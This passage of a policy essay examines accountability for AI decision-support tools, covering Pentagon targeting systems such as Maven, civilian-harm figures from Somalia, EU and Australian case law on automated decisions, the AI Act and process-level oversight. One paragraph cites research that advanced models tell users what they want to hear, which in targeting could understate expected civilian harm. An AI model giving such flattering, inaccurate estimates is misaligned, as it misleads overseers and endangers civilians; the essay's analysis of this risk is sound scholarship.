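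The proposal would cover the second phase of the cycle, where the directive is weakest, but it is hard to decide which tools to leave out. An AI weather forecast or a program that schedules repairs can materially influence whether an aircraft takes off. If every such tool needed the same review as one that proposes people to attack, officials would spend much of their time on tools that raise few questions about who decides. Giere's test from the particle accelerator might help. Under that test, the review would cover tools that affect which target the force attacks, but not tools that only make an attack possible.

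A wider rule would also need people to apply it. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's policy on "Responsible AI". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how a central office provides guidance and the armed services and agencies carry it out. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, only some of them in targeting. The council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, as Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports from the audit. Officials from four parts of the department said they had problems during those months that working together would have helped solve.

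The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible AI principles, which are in a non-binding memo, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten officials cannot represent hundreds of uses, but the answers suggest that nobody in particular may be responsible for a tool after it enters service. The central division responsible for the policy had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October.

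### Maven and the strikes in Somalia

The Pentagon began Maven, the best-known of these tools, in 2017 to find objects in drone video and other images. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after protests. The software company Palantir replaced Google, and its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources on one display. In 2026, GAO described Maven as a flagship project that helps commands locate objects and direct analysts to unusual activity in almost real time.

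Rosen and Anderson-Samways note reports that the Maven Smart System includes Anthropic's model Claude, and write that the Pentagon has used decision-support tools operationally in Iran. Clark likewise says that the department used many of these tools to plan strikes in the war there. These accounts don't establish which attacks depended on the tools or how carefully anyone checked their output.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, gives a more detailed account of an older attack, from the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American surveillance was aimed at his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm workers driving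 home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

The commander had the formal authority and made the final choice, but on Barakat's account there would have been no vehicle to choose without the detection. If that account is right, the attack also shows that one of the two conditions for meaningful human control can be met without the other. Tracing a responsible person is fairly easy, since a commander gave the order. Tracking failed because the process did not respond to who was in the vehicle, the fact that mattered most. The reason for that failure is not public. The commander may have had no time to check, or may have had other information that was wrong.

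Shabibi also compares American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived there, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, which are based on Airwars's records of strikes attributed to American forces.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
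| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but if the later figure was only just above one in five, chance could easily explain the rise.

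Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also relaxed the rules for strikes in part of Somalia by designating it an "area of active hostilities". That could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk in each one. But Maven was intended to speed up targeting, so it may have caused some of the extra strikes too, and it would be wrong to measure its effect only by deaths per strike.

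A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Somalia figures do not support the claim that Maven reduced harm to civilians, but they cannot show that it caused any of the increase.

They also concern an earlier kind of software. An expert quoted by Good Morning America (2026) recalled that a model in about 2019 might detect 20 people in a photograph. A current model can also indicate that none of them was there the day before, describe their vehicle and weapons, and almost write the first draft of an intelligence report. A newer tool could catch errors that the older one missed, but it could also supply a persuasive interpretation along with the detection, which gives the analyst more to check.

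### The case for relying on commanders

Many military lawyers and officials would say that the gap in the directive matters less than it seems. A commander who orders an attack is responsible for it, whether the information came from binoculars, an informer or a program. Binoculars don't need their own rule, and a rule for each new kind of software would soon be out of date and might encourage officers to think that complying with it was enough. Blanchard and Bruun do not endorse this view, but they list taking no specific approach to decision-support tools as one of three reasonable options for governments.

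Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, supports part of this case in his half of the article with Nguyen. He thinks keeping humans responsible and accountable is the right approach to military AI, and sees more continuity than change between the 2026 memorandum and the Biden policy it replaced. But he says this approach only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that others will trust the current White House to do so. The memorandum's most explicit sentence about commanders' accountability also concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy rather than strikes.

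Just Security argues for clearer definitions instead of a new framework. Suppose a commander sends a group of drones against a particular formation of tanks, and the formation scatters before they arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may look for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to it, or whether the commander would be accountable for what they hit. A better definition of a "specific target group" could settle both questions without a new directive.

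Definitions would help with that case because a weapon selects the target, but they help less with the warehouse on the analyst's list. The same article concedes that it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action fit in the current categories, and that autonomy may in future lie mainly in a network of connected systems. An update that covered both would be close to the overhaul rejected in the article's title.

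The general argument about commanders is right that they can be held responsible for using any source carelessly, but it doesn't fully address how to prevent mistakes. Officers can usually ask an informer how he knows something, and they have long experience with the limits of binoculars. With a ranking program, they may need someone else to have tested it, recorded what it left out and told them when it tends to fail. Holding a commander responsible after an attack gives other people little reason to do that work beforehand unless they have duties of their own.

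### One name for each engagement

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon name a person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, keep records that an auditor can read, and submit the tools to legal review. The Senate bill would require a designated commander for each engagement or "class of engagements", however much AI contributed, but it covers only weapon systems.

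Naming one officer as responsible for a targeting decision prevents everyone in a long chain from blaming somebody else or the computer. An officer who knows in advance that they will have to answer for the decision also has a reason to ask for better information, or to refuse to act without it.

The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. This officer could be a general who never sees an individual target. Bovens's objection to hierarchical accountability would then apply, since the penalty could far exceed the general's own fault. Naming one person for a whole class of engagements has the same weakness as the supervisor's signature on a batch of 340.

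Naming someone closer to the attack creates the opposite risk, that the person becomes a moral crumple zone. Suppose an officer has 80 proposed targets to review in a 12-hour shift, which leaves nine minutes for each, without breaks. If careful review takes 30 minutes, the officer can manage only 24. The rule then has to limit the command to 24 approvals per shift or provide more reviewers. Otherwise the officer would be blamed for 56 targets they had no time to review carefully.

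Officers would not catch every error even if they had more time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list failures that researchers have seen in experiments with advanced models, such as telling users what they want to hear. They warn that in targeting, this could mean understating the expected harm to civilians. An officer who sees only the final estimate cannot tell that it is too low, however long they study it. Somebody has to compare earlier estimates with the harm that occurred, which is work for the fourth phase of the cycle.

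The proposal is therefore worth adopting for the approval of an attack, but it should not replace responsibility elsewhere. The named officer should be able to see the evidence, have time to question it and be free to refuse without penalty. Other named people should answer for approving the tool for use, for deciding what it ranks highly and for suspending it when assessments show a pattern of errors. IAPS's records would let an investigator distinguish each person's contribution.

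The attack near Baghdadi's compound shows why naming people besides the commander matters. The military presumably knew from the first night which commander had called in the attack. But Barakat still has no public account of why the software picked out the vehicle, what anyone did to check who was inside, or whether anyone changed the process afterwards.

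## What current law treats as the decision and the system

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems. Civilian rules mostly apply to a decision or an AI system, so before a claimant can demand an explanation, someone must determine which step was the decision or which software makes up the system. Courts in Europe and Australia have identified the decision at very different steps. The EU's AI Act largely avoids the need to identify the decision by regulating tools according to their purpose.

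### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected a narrow reading under which a company that only produces scores could avoid this rule by leaving the last step to its customers.

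SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the items in the calculation and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the dispute to the CJEU.

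Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. On effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that produces the score is itself making an automated decision.

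The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to people like OQ. The bank would generally be unable to explain it, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court called this a "lacuna in legal protection". In Simon's terms, SCHUFA supplied one premise of the bank's decision, and the court treated that premise as a decision because SCHUFA held the explanation. As a result, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as a chance to contest the result.

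In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain. As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough.

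In August 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about an energy supplier that had confirmed a consumer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. According to datenschutz-notizen, the authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) reconstructed the process and found no human involvement.

The authority found two automated decisions in that minute. The credit agency KSV1870 had made one by producing a decisive score. It had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation and no consent, so the authority barred it from scoring the consumer for automated decisions without consent. The supplier had made the other by rejecting the application, but the authority accepted that this automation was necessary for entering into a contract. The supplier could therefore lawfully automate its refusals, even though the agency could not lawfully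 supply the score behind this one. The authority also reprimanded both companies for lack of transparency, and noyb (2025) reports that both must now explain their decisions.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000, and the company accepted the fine. The commissioner's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) says the company had automatically refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit, then failed to explain the refusals properly when they asked. datenschutz-notizen presents this as an application of SCHUFA, but the commissioner's statement mentions neither the ruling nor an outside scoring agency. The fine is better evidence that regulators enforce the duty to explain than that they are starting to treat an earlier step as the decision.

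### Proving that a lender relied on the score

Under SCHUFA, the same credit score can count as a decision at one bank but not at another, depending on how each bank uses it. In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out that an agency has to give people certain information before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. He suggests treating every credit score as a decision, which would be easier to apply but would also cover scores that lenders ignore.

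Boardman and Lölfing, two lawyers at Bird & Bird, argue in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the ruling rests on a "questionable premise", because agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to base a decision solely on the score. But a contract is poor evidence of what loan officers do, and the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding about how banks behaved. Similarly, a supervisor's instructions to "consider all the evidence" would not show how the benefits office behaves.

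How often decisions follow a score is also imperfect evidence of the score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores but would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their income and debts. The score changed only seven results. Similarly, the benefits office suspends most of the people its tool selects, but in the hypothetical audit, more than half of those suspensions did not depend on caseworkers seeing the scores.

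An applicant can't run such an audit on a bank, so a regional court in Bavaria shifted the burden of proof. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the court presumes that an agency's score strongly influenced a business's decision if the business pays for the agency's scores, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is sensible because the companies hold the records that could show otherwise.

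The boundary is still in dispute. In a case before Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the appellant asked whether the right to information depends on a specific decision, or whether perhaps having favoured one "somehow, somewhere, sometime" is enough. The court repeated that the score must decisively guide the other party's conduct.

### A letter without a decision behind it

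In Australia's leading case, Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. In December 2014, an officer named Celantano, who was handling the request, typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43 by the end of January. The letter said this "payout figure" included interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and later testified that he had not decided whether to cancel the interest.

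Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from a bank and paid on time. In 2016, the tax office cancelled only a small part of the interest. He argued that the office had already made its decision in 2014 and could not make another. About $318,000 depended on whether the letter was a decision.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the taxpayer lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia. All three judges agreed that the tax office's letter, read naturally, settled his whole debt. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority still found no decision, because no official had gone through a mental process and reached a conclusion about the interest on the debt. On this view, a decision generally needs both a conclusion in someone's mind and an outward act that expresses it.

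Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought this description was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Australian agencies already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and some statutes expressly allowed a computer program to decide. He proposed asking whether the act fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the outside world would understand it as a decision. He compared the letter to a court order, which is still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended. He doubted the majority's expectation that such cases would be rare, given how much officials and automated systems now depended on each other.

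Kerr's test suits people who have to rely on official letters better, since they can't see what happened in an officer's mind. The majority's test has an advantage when a computer produces something absurd, because a typing error doesn't automatically bind the public. But under Kerr's test, mistakes can still be corrected through an appeal or a rule that lets officials amend slips. The tax office chose not to argue that it had made an invalid decision, so the judges never ruled on that middle course. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear an appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

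If the benefits office suspended people by default when nobody had time to open their files, the majority's test might mean that it had made no decision about them. Pintarich lost because his old debt remained without a new decision, and the same reasoning might let a claimant keep her old award. But if the law allows appeals only against decisions, she might also have nothing to appeal.

### How much human involvement is enough

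Article 22 does not apply if a person genuinely makes the decision. An Austrian case tested this on software much like the benefits office's tool. The public employment service had developed it to sort job seekers into groups with high, medium or low prospects, which affected the support they could receive. The data protection authority prohibited it in 2020. Eurofound's *Austrian court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that a federal court ruled for the employment service on 1 September 2025, finding that its advisers kept full authority to decide.

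According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the advisers had training, could correct the software's values and always interviewed the person first. An interview gives an adviser evidence from outside the tool that the supervisor in the benefits office lacks. But training and permission show only that advisers could depart from the score. Under SCHUFA, how far they followed it in practice also matters, and the workers in Allegheny County showed that people with full discretion can still feel pressure to agree. The employment service won the case, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had already deleted the data and abandoned the project.

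American rules differ on how much a tool must influence a decision before they apply. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires bias audits of hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's regulations narrow this to tools whose output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached by other means. If a manager reads only the top 50 of 1,000 applications ranked by a tool, the ranking may matter little in choosing among those 50, but it is the only factor in rejecting the other 950.

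California adopted privacy regulations in September 2025, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. These rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result.

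Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision. An output could qualify if it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering it. Legislators later postponed the law from February to June 2026 to leave time for changes, so the 2024 wording may no longer be current. A fraud score that caseworkers consider carefully and often reject would probably meet this test but not California's. None of these laws was written for a public benefits office, but they show that whether a system is covered can depend on whether the threshold is influencing human decisions or replacing them.

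The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Act also lets organisations automate significant decisions more freely, generally on the condition that they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

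In the benefits office, a caseworker who reads a file and phones the claimant is meaningfully involved, but a supervisor who spends ten seconds on each name probably isn't. The British test covers involvement in the decision as a whole, so the caseworker's review could satisfy it even if the supervisor's signature adds nothing.

### The AI Act's unit is the system

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates discrete systems. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that only carries out rules written by people generally falls outside this definition. The tool that attached another woman's wages to the claimant's record may therefore not be an AI system, if a person programmed it to match people by name.

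The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement does not change this classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for, so a supplier cannot avoid the classification by adding an approval button. This differs from Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not apply when a human genuinely makes the decision.

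Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for a later assessment. The supplier judges for itself whether its system qualifies and, according to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, registers it in an EU database.

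The Commission's examples show how narrow the exemption is meant to be:

| Possibly exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|
| Sorting visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Giving a caseworker general references to the law | Answering legal questions about a particular applicant's eligibility |
| Translating an application for benefits | Scoring or ranking applications for the assessment |

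The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's reliability, behaviour or economic situation, so a fraud score for a named claimant almost certainly counts as profiling.

Another example in the draft closely resembles the benefits office. A tool flags benefit applications for possible fraud, and a human case handler then investigates. The European Commission classes the tool as high-risk because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or suspension. It also lists tools that prioritise applications when an agency has limited capacity, so the Act does address agenda setting. A tool that only tells the office which caseworker should handle an application, without evaluating eligibility, falls outside the high-risk category.

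A supplier also can't easily avoid the rules by splitting its product into harmless-looking modules. The Commission would treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and would apply the same principle to AI agents that act together. This is close to a process-level rule, but as worded it only combines AI systems with each other, so it doesn't make the limit of 400 reviews or the supervisor's signature part of the system.

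The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and make it suitably accurate and robust. Under Article 14, it must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act doesn't set a minimum or limit how many files one person may approve in an hour.

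These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026. The amendment moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Under the Commission's draft, the duties apply to systems already in use only after a significant change in design, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An office that bought its scoring tool years ago and does not significantly change its design could therefore have until that date.

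The Commission's reading may change as well. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* says the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026.

### The benefits office under each rule

Suppose all these tests applied to the benefits office, both in its original form and with suspension by default.

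| Test | What triggers it | Who bears the duty | What may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | A suspension without genuine review, or a decisive score | The office, and an outside scorer if it uses one | The score, if caseworkers do not draw strongly on it |
| *Pintarich*, majority | An official reaches a conclusion and expresses it | The office | A default suspension that nobody considered |
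| *Pintarich*, dissent | An authorised act that looks like a decision | The office | Ranking that never leads to a letter |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The office | The ranking, if caseworkers properly review the files |
| EU AI Act | A tool intended for a listed use | The tool's provider, and the office as deployer | The fixed matching rule, the review limit and the payment software |

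Items in the last column fall outside one test, though another legal rule may still apply to them. The matching rule, for example, may fall outside the AI Act's definition, but the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate whether or not they use AI. The AI Act also makes deployers responsible for the relevance of the input data they control. The claimant could therefore have a good complaint about the wrong wages without proving that the merging tool was AI or that it decided anything.

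The review limit is harder to bring under the tests in the table, none of which clearly requires anyone to examine a change in the limit before it takes effect. The provider can test whether the scoring tool ranks claims accurately but may not know that the office will read exactly 400 of them. The office knows this but may think of the limit as a staffing matter.

### Knowledge spread along the supply chain

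AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions with little supervision, make it harder to decide who should know what. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act assumes people can define a system's boundaries when they deploy it, that its risks will stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. These assumptions are all less likely to hold for an agent built on a general-purpose language model.

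The Act sets separate duties for the company that provides the model, the company that builds a system from it and the organisation that deploys the system. Each knows something the others may not. If a benefits office used an agent, the model's developer might know how often the model misreads payslips. The agent's builder would know which databases the agent can search, and the office would know that its supervisor has an hour to review 340 names. Someone would need all three facts to estimate how many wrong suspensions the supervisor would miss.

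Passing information down the chain solves only part of this. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools and deploys it. The system's builder depends on the developer for information about the model's limits, but some testing has to happen where people use the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that disclosure duties on providers do not adequately address the problem of many hands.

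The 2026 amendments help somewhat. If the benefits office bought a general-purpose AI system and changed its intended purpose to ranking claimants by fraud risk, the office would legally become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not adapt the system for high-risk use. An office that ignored this restriction would take on a provider's duties without a right to the original provider's help, even though it might be the party least able to test the model.

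Accuracy is also hard to define for some of the tasks agents do. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance while balancing efficiency, fairness and local priorities. There may be no single correct allocation to measure it against. The provider could test whether the agent reads applicants' incomes correctly, but an elected council would be better placed to decide whether a family with children should come before an older person with a disability.

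The Act's three main roles may not cover companies that make the tools an agent uses. For example, a separate company whose search service the agent uses to look up wages provides neither the model nor the agent, and it doesn't deploy the agent. The Act still reaches some of these companies indirectly, because Article 25 requires suppliers of tools or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical help the provider needs. Free and open-source tools are generally exempt, so the developer of a free name-matching program would usually have no duty under that article to tell the agent's builder that the program confuses people who share a name.

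## Oversight rules for a whole decision process

The EU's AI Act, like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, mainly regulates discrete systems. A process-level rule would cover the whole decision process that leads to a missing payment, including the review limit and the supervisor's signature. Such a rule seems to suit the benefits office better, but legislators have good reasons for regulating systems instead.

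### What rules about systems do well

A scoring tool can stay the same between tests, so an inspector can run last year's claims through it, count how many honest claimants it ranks in the top 400, and get the same number a week later. The contract names the tool's supplier. If the law requires the supplier to test the tool and the supplier has no results, the inspector can prove a breach without finding out why any claimant lost her money. The office's whole process is much harder to test because it changes whenever a caseworker falls ill, and no single company made it.

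Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, accept that a regulator can easily check whether a company tested its system, completed the documents and reported incidents. But they object that compliance then becomes box-ticking, which helps only if legislators correctly predicted which steps would prevent harm. The benefits office could have all its documents in order while its supervisor approves 340 suspensions in an hour.

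Rules about systems also need someone who controls the system. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, most proposals for regulating algorithms assume such a party exists. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023), the paper under review, argues that an outcome often depends on several organisations working together, linked by data flows.

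Process-level duties should add to the supplier's tests of its own tool instead of replacing them, because a supplier can usually test its tool more cheaply than each customer can.

### When every part works as designed

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of looking for dangers that a test of one component can miss. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains that she treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if no part breaks. Analysts start with the losses people want to avoid, then draw a control structure showing who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. They ask how each instruction could lead to a loss and what could cause that.

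According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), an instruction can be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, badly timed or in force for the wrong length of time. In the benefits office, the instruction to stop a payment could go wrong in any of these ways.

| Problem with the instruction | Loss | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A fraudulent claim stays in payment | The claim ranks 6,000th |
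| It names the wrong person | An honest claimant cannot pay her rent | Two women share a name |
| It comes too early | She loses money before her payslip arrives | The batch closes before employers reply |
| It lasts too long | She loses her tenancy after the office finds the error | Restarted payments wait for the next payday |

In all four cases, every component could be working as its designers intended. The merging tool, for instance, matches people by name because an engineer designed it to. STPA also covers more than software. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends including in the analysis the organisations and infrastructure the software depends on.

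Claimants should have a say in choosing the losses before the analysis begins. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, allows a loss of fairness to count as well as a loss of money. But *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree about what is unsafe, such as an aeroplane that could crash. People disagree much more about harms from AI. If only the office's managers chose the losses, they might list missed fraud and forget missed rent, and the analysts would never look for the causes of missed rent.

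### Evidence before adoption

Legislators often require a human reviewer to catch a tool's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies, including laws and guidance documents. It finds that most research contradicts the policies' assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms. It also argues that the policies make poor tools easier to adopt, because a human seems to be there to catch the errors.

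Some of these policies have contradictory requirements. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, but upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. As Green points out, a score can't improve decisions without changing some of them.

He would make an agency justify a tool in writing before using it. Some uses, such as those that violate basic rights, would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the tool is trustworthy, software can do most of the work. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show that the tool helps them.

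Developers would run those experiments first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The agency would also plan how to monitor the tool, publish its case and wait for approval by the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

Green's view of reviewers may be too pessimistic, since workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores. But those workers had time, as well as information from outside the tool, which is a good reason to test each arrangement separately. The benefits office could test caseworkers on closed files whose true outcome it knows, showing them scores for some files and not for others. This would delay the tool, but it could expose a harmful pattern before anyone lost money.

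His procedure still begins only when an agency wants to adopt an algorithm, so the benefits office could halve its review limit or start suspending people by default without triggering it. Six changes would extend oversight to the rest of the process.

| Change | Already proposed or in use | Added by inference |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that begin with the outcome | Outcome-based regulation, as Reed and colleagues describe it | Applying it to every component behind a stopped payment |
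| A boundary based on influence | None of the works cited in this section | The whole test |
| A map of who can change what | Leveson's control structures; research on supply chains | Making the map a legal duty |
| An owner, with separate duties for contributors | Shared responsibility along the supply chain, from Reed and colleagues | The owner's power to stop the whole process |
| Regular trials | Experiments and monitoring, from Green | Hiding scores in live cases and sampling unread ones |
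| Fresh review after a change | Disclosure rules for financial outsourcing | Including staffing, screens and defaults |

### Duties that begin with a missing payment

Some regulators already set outcomes that an organisation must achieve, and in theory the reason for a failure doesn't matter. Reed and colleagues give the example of the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence and held that an organisation is responsible for using such a system and acting on its output.

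When the benefits office stops a payment, it could be required to tell the claimant which records it used, correct any errors and, by a fixed date, restore any money she was owed. She would not need to know that the merging tool existed. If the office sent her a letter listing her supposed employers, she would probably see the other woman's wages the day it arrived. If each letter took ten minutes to prepare and check, 340 letters a month would take about 57 hours.

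A duty of this kind cannot reveal fraud among claims that nobody reads, because those claimants get their money and have no reason to complain. In a queue of job applications, the trigger would have to include people whose applications failed without being read, or the duty would miss most of the people the ranking harmed.

Outcome duties can also weaken in practice. Reed and colleagues note that regulators are often lenient with organisations that followed official guidance, so the standard they apply becomes something like due diligence. That leniency may be fair when a regulator sets a fine, but the office should repay the claimant however careful it was.

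### Where the process ends

A decision process has no natural boundary. The claimant's wage data came from an employer's payroll program, and a legislature created her benefit. If every contribution counted as part of the process, the office could never finish its review.

Counterfactual influence can limit which components the rule covers. A component would be covered if a realistic change to it would change which people lose their money. The ranking qualifies, since using a different one changed about 204 of the 340 suspensions in the hypothetical audit. The electricity supply would again be excluded.

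Used alone, this test would leave out the supervisor, because an automatic signature could replace the supervisor without changing anything in the audit. Yet an inspector should find checks that have no effect. A numerical threshold could also leave out the matching rule. If the merging tool gets ten records wrong each month, it can account for at most ten of the 340 suspensions, or about 3%, but one of those suspensions led to a woman losing her home.

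The boundary should therefore also include anyone with formal authority to stop the result, and people with more influence should have more duties. Whoever maintains the matching rule might only have to report changes and investigate errors, while whoever controls the ranking would also have to support regular trials. The audits take the most time. Reviewing all 240 new files that a different ranking brought up would take the caseworkers more than half a month, so the office would probably review a sample.

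This boundary makes it harder for firms to escape the rule by splitting up the work. Suppose the office hired one company to score claims and another to sort them. The rule would apply to the second company, even if it said it only arranged numbers, because its list would determine who comes under review.

Companies could still move work abroad to exploit differences between countries' rules. Cobbe and colleagues list this regulatory arbitrage among the problems of cross-border supply chains. Reed and colleagues add that a foreign supplier's government may object if another country tries to regulate the supplier. Even then, a domestic regulator could forbid the benefits office from using a ranking that nobody is allowed to examine.

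### A map of who can change what

The office's map would be a version of Leveson's control structure. It would show who can correct each part of the process and whether that person hears about errors.

| What might need to change | Who can change it | Who notices the problem first |
|---|---|---|
| Matching people by name alone | The data manager | The claimant |
| Sorting by risk instead of expected loss | The contractor, on the director's instructions | Nobody, without an audit |
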